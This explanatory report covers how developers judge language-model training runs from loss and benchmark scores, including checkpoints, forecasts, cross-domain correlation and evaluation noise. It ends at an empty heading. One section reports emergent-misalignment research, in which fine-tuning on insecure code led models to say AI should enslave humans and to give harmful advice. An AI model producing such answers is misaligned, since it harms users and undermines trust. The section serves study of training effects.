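# Judging a training run by one benchmark score, and reverting it when one domain drops

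## Training runs, checkpoints and benchmark scores

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, means automatically adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output fits a body of text or earns a reward. This takes days to months, and developers cannot tell from the weights alone whether it is going well, so they test the model at intervals and act on the scores. They may keep the newest version, return to an older one, change the training setup or abandon the run. Judging a training run means making these choices from measurements, often just one.

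### What a training run does

A training run is one continuous process of adjusting a model's weights, using data or rewards and following one recipe. The recipe fixes the data, the learning rate (how large each adjustment is) and other settings.

A training run repeats a short cycle called a step. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on saving the state of training, divides the step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data with its current weights. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which describes how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Finally, in the update, an algorithm called the optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the weights. The optimiser also updates its own records, such as a running average of recent gradients.

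In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes how it trained six open models. Training the largest took 450,000 steps in the first stage alone, and each step used about 34 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

That first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in web pages, code, scientific articles and other text. It uses most of the computing power, at least 90 per cent for the models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

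Pretraining commonly ends in a cooldown, a final phase in which the learning rate falls. For the small model in *SmolLM3* (2025), Hugging Face held the learning rate steady and then lowered it to zero over the last tenth of the steps. In the same phase, it raised the share of code in the data from 15 to 24 per cent and that of mathematics from 10 to 13. The falling learning rate and the new data mix are therefore both possible causes of any change in score during this cooldown. The K2 Team instead kept five of its six models at the full learning rate to the end of pretraining, averaged the last few saved versions, and lowered the rate only in "mid-training", an intermediate stage on more carefully chosen data. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that the decay should be left out of pretraining so that the model responds better to the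 stage that follows.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a program or another judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many developers add preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. The order of these stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the versions that several open projects released: OLMo 2 went through preference tuning before reinforcement learning, Apertus 1.5 went through them in the opposite order, and one variant of OLMo 3 skipped supervised fine-tuning.

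Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights. This report counts each stage as a separate run because each has its own recipe. Runs vary considerably in length. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days for pretraining and the other stages of the 32-billion-parameter base model, then about nine days for everything after that.

### What a checkpoint stores

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in a run, from which training can resume. *FastPersist* (2024) lists four main components: the weights, the optimiser's records, the position in the data and the learning-rate schedule. A run resumed without the position would repeat or skip some data. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) counts the optimiser's records as essential to a successful restart, since without them the next update would differ from the one the run was about to make.

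Checkpoints are also large. In the set-up that *FastPersist* describes as common for large models, each weight takes 2 bytes and the optimiser's records for it take 12. A model with seven billion weights therefore needs 14 gigabytes for the weights and another 84 for the optimiser.

The weights alone are enough to use or test a model, and a developer can also start a new training run from them. The K2 Team did this halfway through pretraining its largest model. It changed the data, discarded the optimiser's saved state, and raised the learning rate again from near zero over 1,000 steps. Loading a full checkpoint would instead have continued the old run from where it stopped.

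Full checkpoints let developers revert, which means discarding the training done since an earlier checkpoint and resuming from there. Developers can revert only to checkpoints that are still on disk. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and eventually deleted most of them, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps for evaluation. At step 84,114, the error measure of the team's largest model began to climb, and it rose from about 0.9 to 5.4. The team resumed from step 82,001, and the problem did not recur when the model trained through the same steps again. Reverting does not always work so quickly. Near step 199,540, the same model failed again in five of the six attempts that got that far, until the engineers went back more than 3,000 steps.

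### How answers become a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that yields a number. Suppose a benchmark has 200 word problems, including this one: "A train covers 180 kilometres in two hours. What is its average speed in kilometres per hour?" A script takes the last number in the model's reply and awards one point if it matches the stored answer, 90. A reply that spells out "ninety" earns nothing, although it is right, so the score depends partly on how the model writes its answers. A model that earns 130 points scores 65 per cent. If it earns 134 after further training, it scores 67 per cent, a gain of two percentage points, or four problems.

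Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long practical guide by the developers of SmolLM3, distinguishes three forms of benchmark question. In the first, the model picks a letter from options in the prompt. In the second, it writes a free answer. In the third, the tester leaves the options out of the prompt and computes the probability the model assigns to each one as a continuation. Models early in training do poorly on the lettered form even when comparing probabilities already gives a useful signal, so a low score at that point may reflect the format more than the model's knowledge.

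Benchmarks also differ in size. MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, has about 14,000 questions, while HumanEval, a test of programming, has 164, so one problem shifts the HumanEval score by 0.6 points. Some of the change in any score is due to chance.

A domain is an area of ability or behaviour that a developer measures separately, such as mathematics, coding, honesty or long documents. One domain may contain several benchmarks. For example, Ettinger and colleagues put four under mathematics and three under coding.

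The score is a proxy for the quality one cares about, since nobody trains a model just to solve those particular problems. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that the two can differ meaningfully. Even the wider figure covers only questions of that kind. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, treats validity as a property of the interpretation of a score. On that view, the same word problems can be good evidence about school arithmetic and poor evidence about mathematical research.

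When a developer looks at a test also matters. A developer consults a development set while decisions are still open and leaves a held-out set unused until they are final. A developer who checks a held-out set mid-run and changes the recipe in response has turned it into a development set, even though the questions are the same.

### Loss is a different measurement

During pretraining the number on the developer's screen is usually the loss. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

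$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model expected with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one that it expected with probability 0.1 adds 2.3. Lower is better.

Training loss is this quantity on the data the model learns from. Validation loss is the same quantity on text kept out of training, and it shows whether the improvement carries over to new text. The two can move in opposite directions. When the K2 Team halved the batch size in trials on small models, training loss at one model size fell by 5.1 per cent while validation loss rose by 0.1 per cent.

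Loss values can be compared only when they are measured under similar conditions. Hugging Face points out that Wikipedia text is easier to predict than ordinary web pages, so training on it gives a lower loss without necessarily producing a more capable model. The largest K2-Horizon model finished the first part of pretraining at a loss of 0.88 and the second part, eight trillion tokens later, at 0.98. The two parts used different data, so the higher loss is not evidence that the model got worse.

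Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and it can change when the loss does not. At one evaluation during mid-training, a smaller K2-Horizon model had dropped by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The training loss showed no corresponding spike. By the next evaluation, both scores were higher than before the drop. A developer who reverted at the first bad score would have discarded a run that was about to recover.

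### Three decisions and the possible reactions

When a run has finished, its developer compares the result with the starting point or with a rival recipe to judge whether the recipe worked. Choosing among checkpoints is a narrower decision about which saved version to keep, made when the run is over or nearly over. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a guide to the PyTorch software, mentions the common habit of keeping the version with the best validation loss. Reacting to a drop in mid-run is harder in one respect, because the developer must act before knowing how the run would have ended.

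The reactions open to a developer are these:

- **Continue:** train on from the present state and watch whether the score recovers.
- **Revert:** discard the training since an earlier checkpoint and go on from there.
- **Branch:** train several versions from one checkpoint under different conditions and compare them.
- **Repair:** keep the present model and correct the fault, for instance with different data.
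- **Stop:** end the run, and either use what exists or start afresh.

Developers of open models have used all of these approaches. The K2 Team continued training through a one-step jump in the loss, which did no harm. The developers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 ran the final phase three times with the data in different orders, then averaged the three results. In a run by Marin, an open model project, the loss became unstable between steps 70,000 and 80,000, and the developers fixed it by changing the model's architecture. Hugging Face restarted the main run of SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens. The restart and the search for the fault used about 46,000 hours of processor time, a sixth of what the main run took.

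### An invented run

Later sections return to the following made-up example. A developer fine-tunes a model and saves checkpoints. Before and after the run, the developer tests the model in ten domains, using one 500-question benchmark for each.

| Domain | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61 | 64 | +3 |
| Coding | 54 | 56 | +2 |
| General knowledge | 70 | 71 | +1 |
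| Science | 48 | 50 | +2 |
| Reasoning | 66 | 69 | +3 |
| Following instructions | 78 | 80 | +2 |
| Languages other than English | 63 | 64 | +1 |
| Use of software tools | 45 | 47 | +2 |
| Honesty | 72 | 73 | +1 |
| Long documents | 68 | 64 | −4 |
| **Average** | **62.5** | **63.8** | **+1.3** |

Scores rose by 1 to 3 points in nine domains and fell by 4 points in one, which is 20 more wrong answers out of 500. Real runs produce this pattern too. Hugging Face found that SmolLM3 was better at mathematics, science, coding, chat and several other areas after preference tuning, but worse on benchmarks with long documents.

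A developer who looks only at the average score will keep the new model, while one who reverts whenever any domain drops will discard it and lose the gains in the other nine. A customer who wants a model to read contracts may care only about the domain that dropped.

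## What one score can say about a training run

Suppose the developer in the invented run had tested only coding and seen the score rise from 54 to 56 per cent. To conclude that the run went well, the developer would have to assume that the coding score represents the other nine domains. Relying on one measure is somewhat reasonable, because scores in different domains tend to rise together and one measure, validation loss, is predictable and takes little compute to measure.

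### The case for validation loss

To measure validation loss, the developer only has to run the model over held-out text, with no answers to grade. Each token contributes a small amount to the loss, so it changes gradually, whereas accuracy on 164 programming problems changes in jumps.

Developers can also predict the loss of a large run before they start it. They train a series of small models, plot each one's loss against the computation it used, and extend the curve to the size they are planning. Such a curve, called a scaling law, often has the form

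$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation, $E$ is a floor that more computation cannot lower, and $A$ and $\alpha$ come from the small runs. With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, each tenfold increase in computation removes about a fifth of the remaining gap between the loss and the floor. If the large run ends well above the curve, something has probably gone wrong, even if the loss looks respectable on its own.

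Marin publishes its forecasts in advance, so the team cannot adjust them to fit the result. One forecast was for Delphi, a suite of models of increasing size. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description published with one of those models, reports that the team predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2 per cent, from runs that used 300 times less computation.

In spring 2026 the team forecast the loss of a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for any one token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the forecast as 2.252, and Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that the actual loss was within 1 per cent of it. One per cent of that loss is about 0.02, so the probability the model typically gave to the next token was within about 2 per cent of the forecast.

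Marin's largest run so far, with 535 billion parameters, also had a public forecast. Open Athena, which Marin joined in 2025, published a predicted score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on text from many sources, in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). In early September, Hall said the run was matching the team's predictions so far. Pretraining finished on 5 November, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). Dial's plot of the training loss marks two changes in the data and two increases in the length of text the model reads at once. Any of these can shift the training loss. Paloma is a better basis for a forecast because its text stays the same throughout the run.

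These are Marin's own accounts, but the team posts its predictions publicly, so outsiders can check them. Such forecasts are useful for detecting serious faults but much less useful for making small choices. For instance, the 0.1 per cent rise in validation loss in the K2 Team's batch-size trials is smaller than the margin of error in either of Marin's completed forecasts.

### From loss to ability

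A low loss is useful only if it comes with abilities that people want, so Marin also forecasts benchmark scores, in two steps. The first step predicts a graded measure, such as the probability the model gives the correct option. The second converts that measure into accuracy, using an S-shaped curve fitted to other models.

The graded measure is necessary because accuracy can hide early progress. Suppose a question has four options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 0.10 to 0.24, while a wrong option stays at 0.30. The model has improved, but it still picks the wrong answer and scores zero. In the Delphi suite, accuracy stayed near chance in runs that used fewer than about $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, even when the probabilities were improving smoothly. However, the conversion assumes that a new model turns probabilities into correct answers at the same rate as the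 models used to fit the curve, which may not be true of a run with unusual data.

Comparing the loss of models from different developers is harder still. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, which is $e^L$, as a common measure for the industry. A loss of 2.252 corresponds to a perplexity of about 9.5, as if the model were choosing among 9.5 equally likely tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the idea but points out that models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a sentence into 25 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another splits it into 20 tokens with an average loss of 2.4. Their total losses are 50 and 48, so the second model predicted the sentence better despite its higher loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes corrects for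 this difference in tokenization.

His other objection, which is more serious for anyone judging a finished model, is that perplexity measures only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's published graph, although almost three years separate them. The commentary attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training stages and reasoning models. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data for the graph, and a change of tokeniser between models may have distorted it. Even so, a developer who tracked only perplexity would have missed most of the improvement.

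### The common factor in benchmark scores

Benchmarks measure the finished model directly, and they rank models more similarly than their different subjects would suggest. The research organisation Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so a model's rank in coding is a fairly good guide to its rank in mathematics.

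Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of what remains. The first sum, or component, captured about half the variation. The benchmarks that dominate it cover science questions, programming and competition mathematics, and all have positive weights of similar size. Epoch AI therefore interprets this component as general capability.

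The second component was much smaller. Epoch AI compared it with components from random data of the same shape and found it only borderline significant, while the remaining components looked like noise. The second component gives positive weight to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to understanding video and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why it is called "Claudiness". The five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

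Half the variation is a lot for one factor to explain, but the other half remains unexplained. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the five nearest neighbours in the data. This may make the benchmarks look more alike than they would in a complete table.

Epoch AI also combines 39 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind it. Each model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$, chosen so that the curve

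$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

fits the known results as closely as possible. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because models and benchmarks share one scale, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if every test the old one took has since become too easy. Epoch AI also publishes the curve for each benchmark, so readers can convert an index value back into the score they should expect.

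With positive slopes, a rise in $C_m$ raises the expected score on every benchmark, so the invented run's pattern of nine rises and one fall can appear only as a departure from the curves. The index is useful for ranking models released years apart, but, like an average, it doesn't show the trade-off a developer needs to see when one domain drops.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that do many things and developers work on all of them. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional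 at advanced mathematics.

If mathematical and scientific ability are separate, a gain in mathematics is evidence of a gain in science only when the training recipe also covered science.

### Whether mathematical training helps elsewhere

Developers often use mathematics to demonstrate progress in reasoning. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models given extra reasoning training on mathematics, science questions, coding, agent planning and instruction following. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to the other domains.

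Those models differed in many ways besides their mathematical training, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B only on mathematics, some by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate solutions, and others by reinforcement learning. The versions trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other domains, while the fine-tuned versions often lost general abilities. Supervised fine-tuning also changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

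This result is evidence against the strongest form of both explanations. Some mathematical gains transfer, so the abilities are not wholly separate, but transfer depends on the training method. A developer would therefore have to know which method produced a higher mathematics score before drawing any conclusion from it about coding. The controlled comparison used only one model, so the two methods may differ less in other models.

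### Better after fine-tuning, worse at the end

A score can also mislead within its own domain if more training follows. Developers commonly judge supervised fine-tuning by the score at the end of that stage, then start reinforcement learning from the highest-scoring model. Separate teams often run the two stages, and each tries to improve its own scores.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether the best model after fine-tuning is still the best after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Llama 3, Mistral NeMo and Qwen3 models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on worked solutions to mathematical problems, varying which solutions each model saw, how many and how often. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, with at least four runs per recipe. They scored the models on seven mathematics benchmarks, averaging over 64 attempts.

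For Llama 3, the score after fine-tuning accounted for only 43 per cent of the variation in the final score, partly because of repetition. When Mistral NeMo was trained repeatedly on the same examples, its fine-tuning score kept rising for up to four passes, but its final score stopped improving after two. Qwen3's score declined after reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning had raised it substantially.

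The choice of examples caused a similar reversal. Models fine-tuned on the shortest solutions improved faster than models fine-tuned on a random selection, because short solutions are closer to what the model already writes and so are easier to learn. After reinforcement learning, however, the models fine-tuned on short solutions scored significantly lower than the others.

Suppose model A solves half the problems every time and never solves the others, while model B solves each problem in four out of ten attempts. On a single attempt, A scores 50 per cent and B scores 40. But reinforcement learning has nothing to reward on the problems A never solves, whereas B produces some correct attempts on every problem.

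The measure that separates them is pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. At $k = 64$, A still scores 50 per cent, while B scores almost 100.

Kang and colleagues propose two predictors of the final score, pass@64 and the loss on held-out solutions. As a model trains repeatedly on the same examples, this loss eventually rises even while accuracy keeps improving. Models with a higher loss gain less from reinforcement learning. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the final score.

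| What differed in fine-tuning | Model | Score after fine-tuning | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | not usable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | not usable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss does not work for comparing models trained on different selections of examples, because part of the difference in loss comes from the data. Kang and colleagues suggest discarding any model with both a lower score and a higher loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64. To predict the final score itself, a developer can train a few of the models with reinforcement learning and fit a line to the results.

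The ordinary score still has a rank correlation of 0.75, which is enough to rule out poor candidates but not to choose confidently among good ones. The evidence for the replacements is limited to mathematics and one reinforcement-learning method, and the table omits Qwen3 because its final scores hardly differed between recipes. The researchers report the best result for each recipe, so the figures may partly reflect luck. Pass@64 also takes a lot of compute, since the model must attempt each problem at least 64 times.

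### Overtraining in pretraining

Pretraining can produce the same kind of reversal, and there the misleading number may be the loss itself. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining. One of the models was OLMo-1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters. Extending its pretraining from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion tokens improved the base model. But after both checkpoints were fine-tuned to follow instructions, as they would be for people to use, the 3-trillion-token version did more than 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks.

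The researchers attribute this to the model becoming more sensitive as pretraining continues, so that the same amount of change to the weights does more damage to what it has learned. They found the effect even when they changed the weights randomly instead of fine-tuning, which suggests that the fine-tuning data was not the cause.

The finding shows that a developer cannot choose a pretraining checkpoint by its loss alone when fine-tuning will follow. It does not set a general limit on pretraining, because the OLMo example concerns a small model with an extremely long run for its size, and the point at which more data becomes harmful depends on how strongly the next stage changes the weights.

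### Changes outside the tested domain

In all these cases the developer measured the domain that mattered, though at the wrong time. Training can also change behaviour that nobody thought to test. In the best-known example, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. All the examples were about programming.

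The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that follows from training on a narrow task.

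Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not develop the behaviour, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not develop it when the user in the examples asked for the code for a computer security class. So what the model learned depended on the apparent purpose of the insecure code as well as the code itself.

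Other groups have since reproduced the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers found it after reinforcement learning as well as after supervised fine-tuning.

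The percentages depend heavily on the questions, and the models in the original experiment behaved normally in most of their answers. Most of these data sets were deliberately harmful, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary fine-tuning has such effects. For judging a run, it matters most that some of the damage appeared outside coding. A developer who tested only coding could have found the security flaws with a suitable test, but no coding score would have revealed the answers about enslaving humans.

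### Why checkpoints differ from a collection of models

These findings are consistent with a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, because that figure comes from comparing many different models, whereas a developer judging a run compares versions of one model. Epoch AI itself cautions that benchmarks covering a wide range of dates show higher correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

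A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose the score of model $m$ in domain $j$ is

$$s_{mj} = g_m + e_{mj},$$

where $g_m$ is general capability and $e_{mj}$ is whatever is specific to that model in that domain. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to $g$, and equally variable in both domains, the correlation between the domains is

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)}{\operatorname{Var}(g) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

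Across models of different ages and sizes, general capability might have a standard deviation of 15 points and the domain-specific part of each score a standard deviation of 5, which gives a correlation between two domains of $r = 225/250 = 0.90$. Checkpoints from one run share the same architecture and most of their training, so their general capability might have a standard deviation of only 2 points. If the standard deviation of the specific part is still 5, the correlation falls to $4/29$, or about 0.14. It falls because the checkpoints differ much less in the general capability that moves both scores together, not because the two domains are less related.

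The correlation can become negative. A recipe that uses more of its data for code has less left for long documents, so one specific part may rise as the other falls. If the correlation between the specific parts is −0.5, the correlation between the scores in this example is about −0.29. A checkpoint with a better coding score would then tend to score worse on long documents.

These numbers are invented, and a real run can behave differently. Early in pretraining, general capability changes quickly and most scores may well rise together. The specific parts are likely to matter more late in a run or during fine-tuning on narrow data, which is also when developers most often have to choose between checkpoints.

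The cause of the correlation also matters. If scores rise together because developers work on every domain at once, as in Epoch AI's contingent world, then past correlations offer little assurance about the other domains when a run trains only one.

### When one score is enough

Relying on one number is easiest to justify when a pretraining run repeats a tested recipe at a larger size. The developer already knows what loss to expect, measures it on a fixed text and only wants to know whether something has broken. Marin's forecasts meet these conditions, but would meet them less well if the developer changed the tokeniser or used the same number to decide how much mathematics to include in the data.

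When another training stage follows, the developer needs evidence that the score predicts the result of that stage. The developer can get this evidence by trying the later stage on a few candidates, as Kang and colleagues suggest. It applies only to similar models and data, so the developer needs to check again when the training recipe changes.

A single benchmark can also be enough for a model with a single purpose. If a model will only extract dates from invoices, its developer has little reason to care how well it does chemistry. One benchmark is not enough once users can type whatever they like, because they may encounter behaviour that the benchmark didn't test, as with the models that learned to write insecure code.

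Even in these cases, the difference must be larger than the measurement noise, and selecting for the score must not have made it meaningless (Goodhart's law). Stopping a run requires less evidence than approving one. When the loss of its largest model shot up, the K2 Team knew something was wrong without a second benchmark. But a two-point rise in coding would give the developer in the invented run no reason to suspect that the model had become worse with long documents.

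## Telling a real change in score from noise

A score can move by several points even when the model has not become better or worse. The noise floor is the spread of scores when nothing meaningful has changed. The developer in the invented run needs to know it before treating the 4-point drop on long documents as damage. Four sources of variation contribute to the noise floor, and an ordinary error bar covers only two of them.

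| Source of variation | What differs | Does an ordinary error bar cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Question sampling | Which questions ended up in the benchmark | Yes |
| Decoding | The random choices a model makes while writing an answer | Yes |
| Seed and data order | The random starting point of a training run and the order of its examples | No |
| Neighbouring checkpoints | The moment at which the developer saved the model | No |

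### Which questions the benchmark contains

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. Another draw, equally good, would give the same model a somewhat different score. If the model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the typical size of this error, called the standard error, is

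$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. At a score of 50 per cent, 36 questions give a standard error of 8.3 points and an interval of about ±16 points. With 500 questions the standard error is 2.2 points and the interval ±4.4. A developer who wants to halve the interval needs four times as many questions.

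*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. Verma at first chose checkpoints by their scores on about 36 questions per data set. One checkpoint scored 66.7 per cent on TriviaQA and 41.7 per cent on Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions, but only 55.6 and 35.0 per cent when tested on 500 questions from each. Some neighbouring checkpoints also changed places in the ranking, though the one he had ranked first stayed first.

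Drops of 7 and 11 points are well within the ±16 that the formula gives for 36 questions, so sampling error alone could account for either. The likely reason both scores fell is that Verma had picked the peaks, and scores chosen for being high tend to be inflated. This is one practitioner's record of his own project, but the same arithmetic applies to any 36-question test.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks include several questions about the same text. A model that misreads the text may get all of them wrong, so the developer learns less from ten questions about one document than from ten questions about ten documents. Miller corrects for this by treating each group of related questions as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. On MGSM, which has the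 same 250 problems in several languages, it was nearly twice as large. Tests of long documents are especially likely to have clustered questions.

Published error bars may be too narrow for other reasons too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. If that is right, a stated margin of ±4 points should be about ±7 to ±10.

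### Random decoding

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Let $x$ be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single answer around that chance. Miller splits the variance of the score into

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}.$$

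The first term comes from differences in question difficulty, and the second comes from decoding. When the model answers each question once, the scores contain both kinds of variation, so the ordinary standard error covers both.

A developer can have the model answer every question $K$ times and average the scores, which divides the decoding term by $K$. Miller gives an example in which the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variation between questions remains.

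Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how freely the model departs from its most probable token. In a similar example with true-or-false questions, the model then always answers correctly a question it would have got right 60 per cent of the time, and always misses one it would have got right 40 per cent of the time. The variation between questions triples, the total variation stays the same, and averaging more answers to each question no longer helps.

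On most benchmarks, randomness in decoding changes the score only slightly. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives results for three runs of each model on each benchmark, with only the random seed for decoding changed. Almost 90 per cent of the results varied by less than a point. The exceptions were mostly on small tests, and the largest variation was on a benchmark of 100 questions, where the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points on 30 competition problems, even after averaging 32 answers to each.

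Developers sometimes publish the standard deviation across repeated runs as the uncertainty of the score, but repeats on the same questions cannot show how much the score depends on the choice of questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret video, notes this limit in its own repeats. Three runs of one model had a standard deviation of less than half a point, but all three used the same questions.

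### Comparing two checkpoints question by question

If two checkpoints had answered separate sets of questions, their errors would combine as

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}.$$

In the invented run, the scores of 68 and 64 per cent each have a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 3.0. The 95 per cent interval for the change runs from −9.9 to +1.9 points, which includes zero, so on this calculation the developer cannot tell the drop from no change.

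But both checkpoints answered the same 500 questions. If the set happens to be hard, it lowers both scores, and most of the effect cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. Miller therefore recommends taking the difference on each question first and computing the standard error from those differences. For answers that are simply right or wrong, this gives

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,},$$

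where $b$ is the number of questions that only the earlier checkpoint got right and $c$ the number that only the later one got right. In the invented run $b - c$ must be 20, but the table shows three of the ways this could happen.

| Right only before | Right only after | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 15 | 1.4 | −6.7 to −1.3 |
| 80 | 60 | 2.4 | −8.6 to +0.6 |
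| 122 | 102 | 3.0 | −9.9 to +1.9 |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if the two checkpoints' answers were unrelated, and it reproduces the earlier wide interval. The interval excludes zero if at most about 105 answers changed between right and wrong. A developer who has kept only the two percentages cannot do this calculation, so it helps to save the result for every question.

If those results are lost, the standard error of one score can serve as a rough estimate of the paired standard error of the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the two are usually about equal, across more than 100,000 pairs of models. For the invented run, that gives an interval of about ±4.1 points, just wide enough to include no change. The true interval is probably narrower, because two versions of one model should agree more often than two unrelated models.

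Pairing works best when combined with averaging over repeated answers. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, Wang finds that two models scoring about 50 per cent must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, if the comparison is unpaired and uses single answers. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Pairing cancels much of the variation between questions. In most of Wang's comparisons, the larger part of the remaining noise comes from decoding, which averaging reduces.

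Wang also warns against reading too much into a plot of scores over training. Even if run B stays above run A at every checkpoint, a different set of questions might have favoured A, because every point on the plot comes from the same questions. He illustrates this with two runs that started from the same checkpoint and were scored on 500 software-repair tasks. A paired comparison put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. Averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

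### Training again with a different seed

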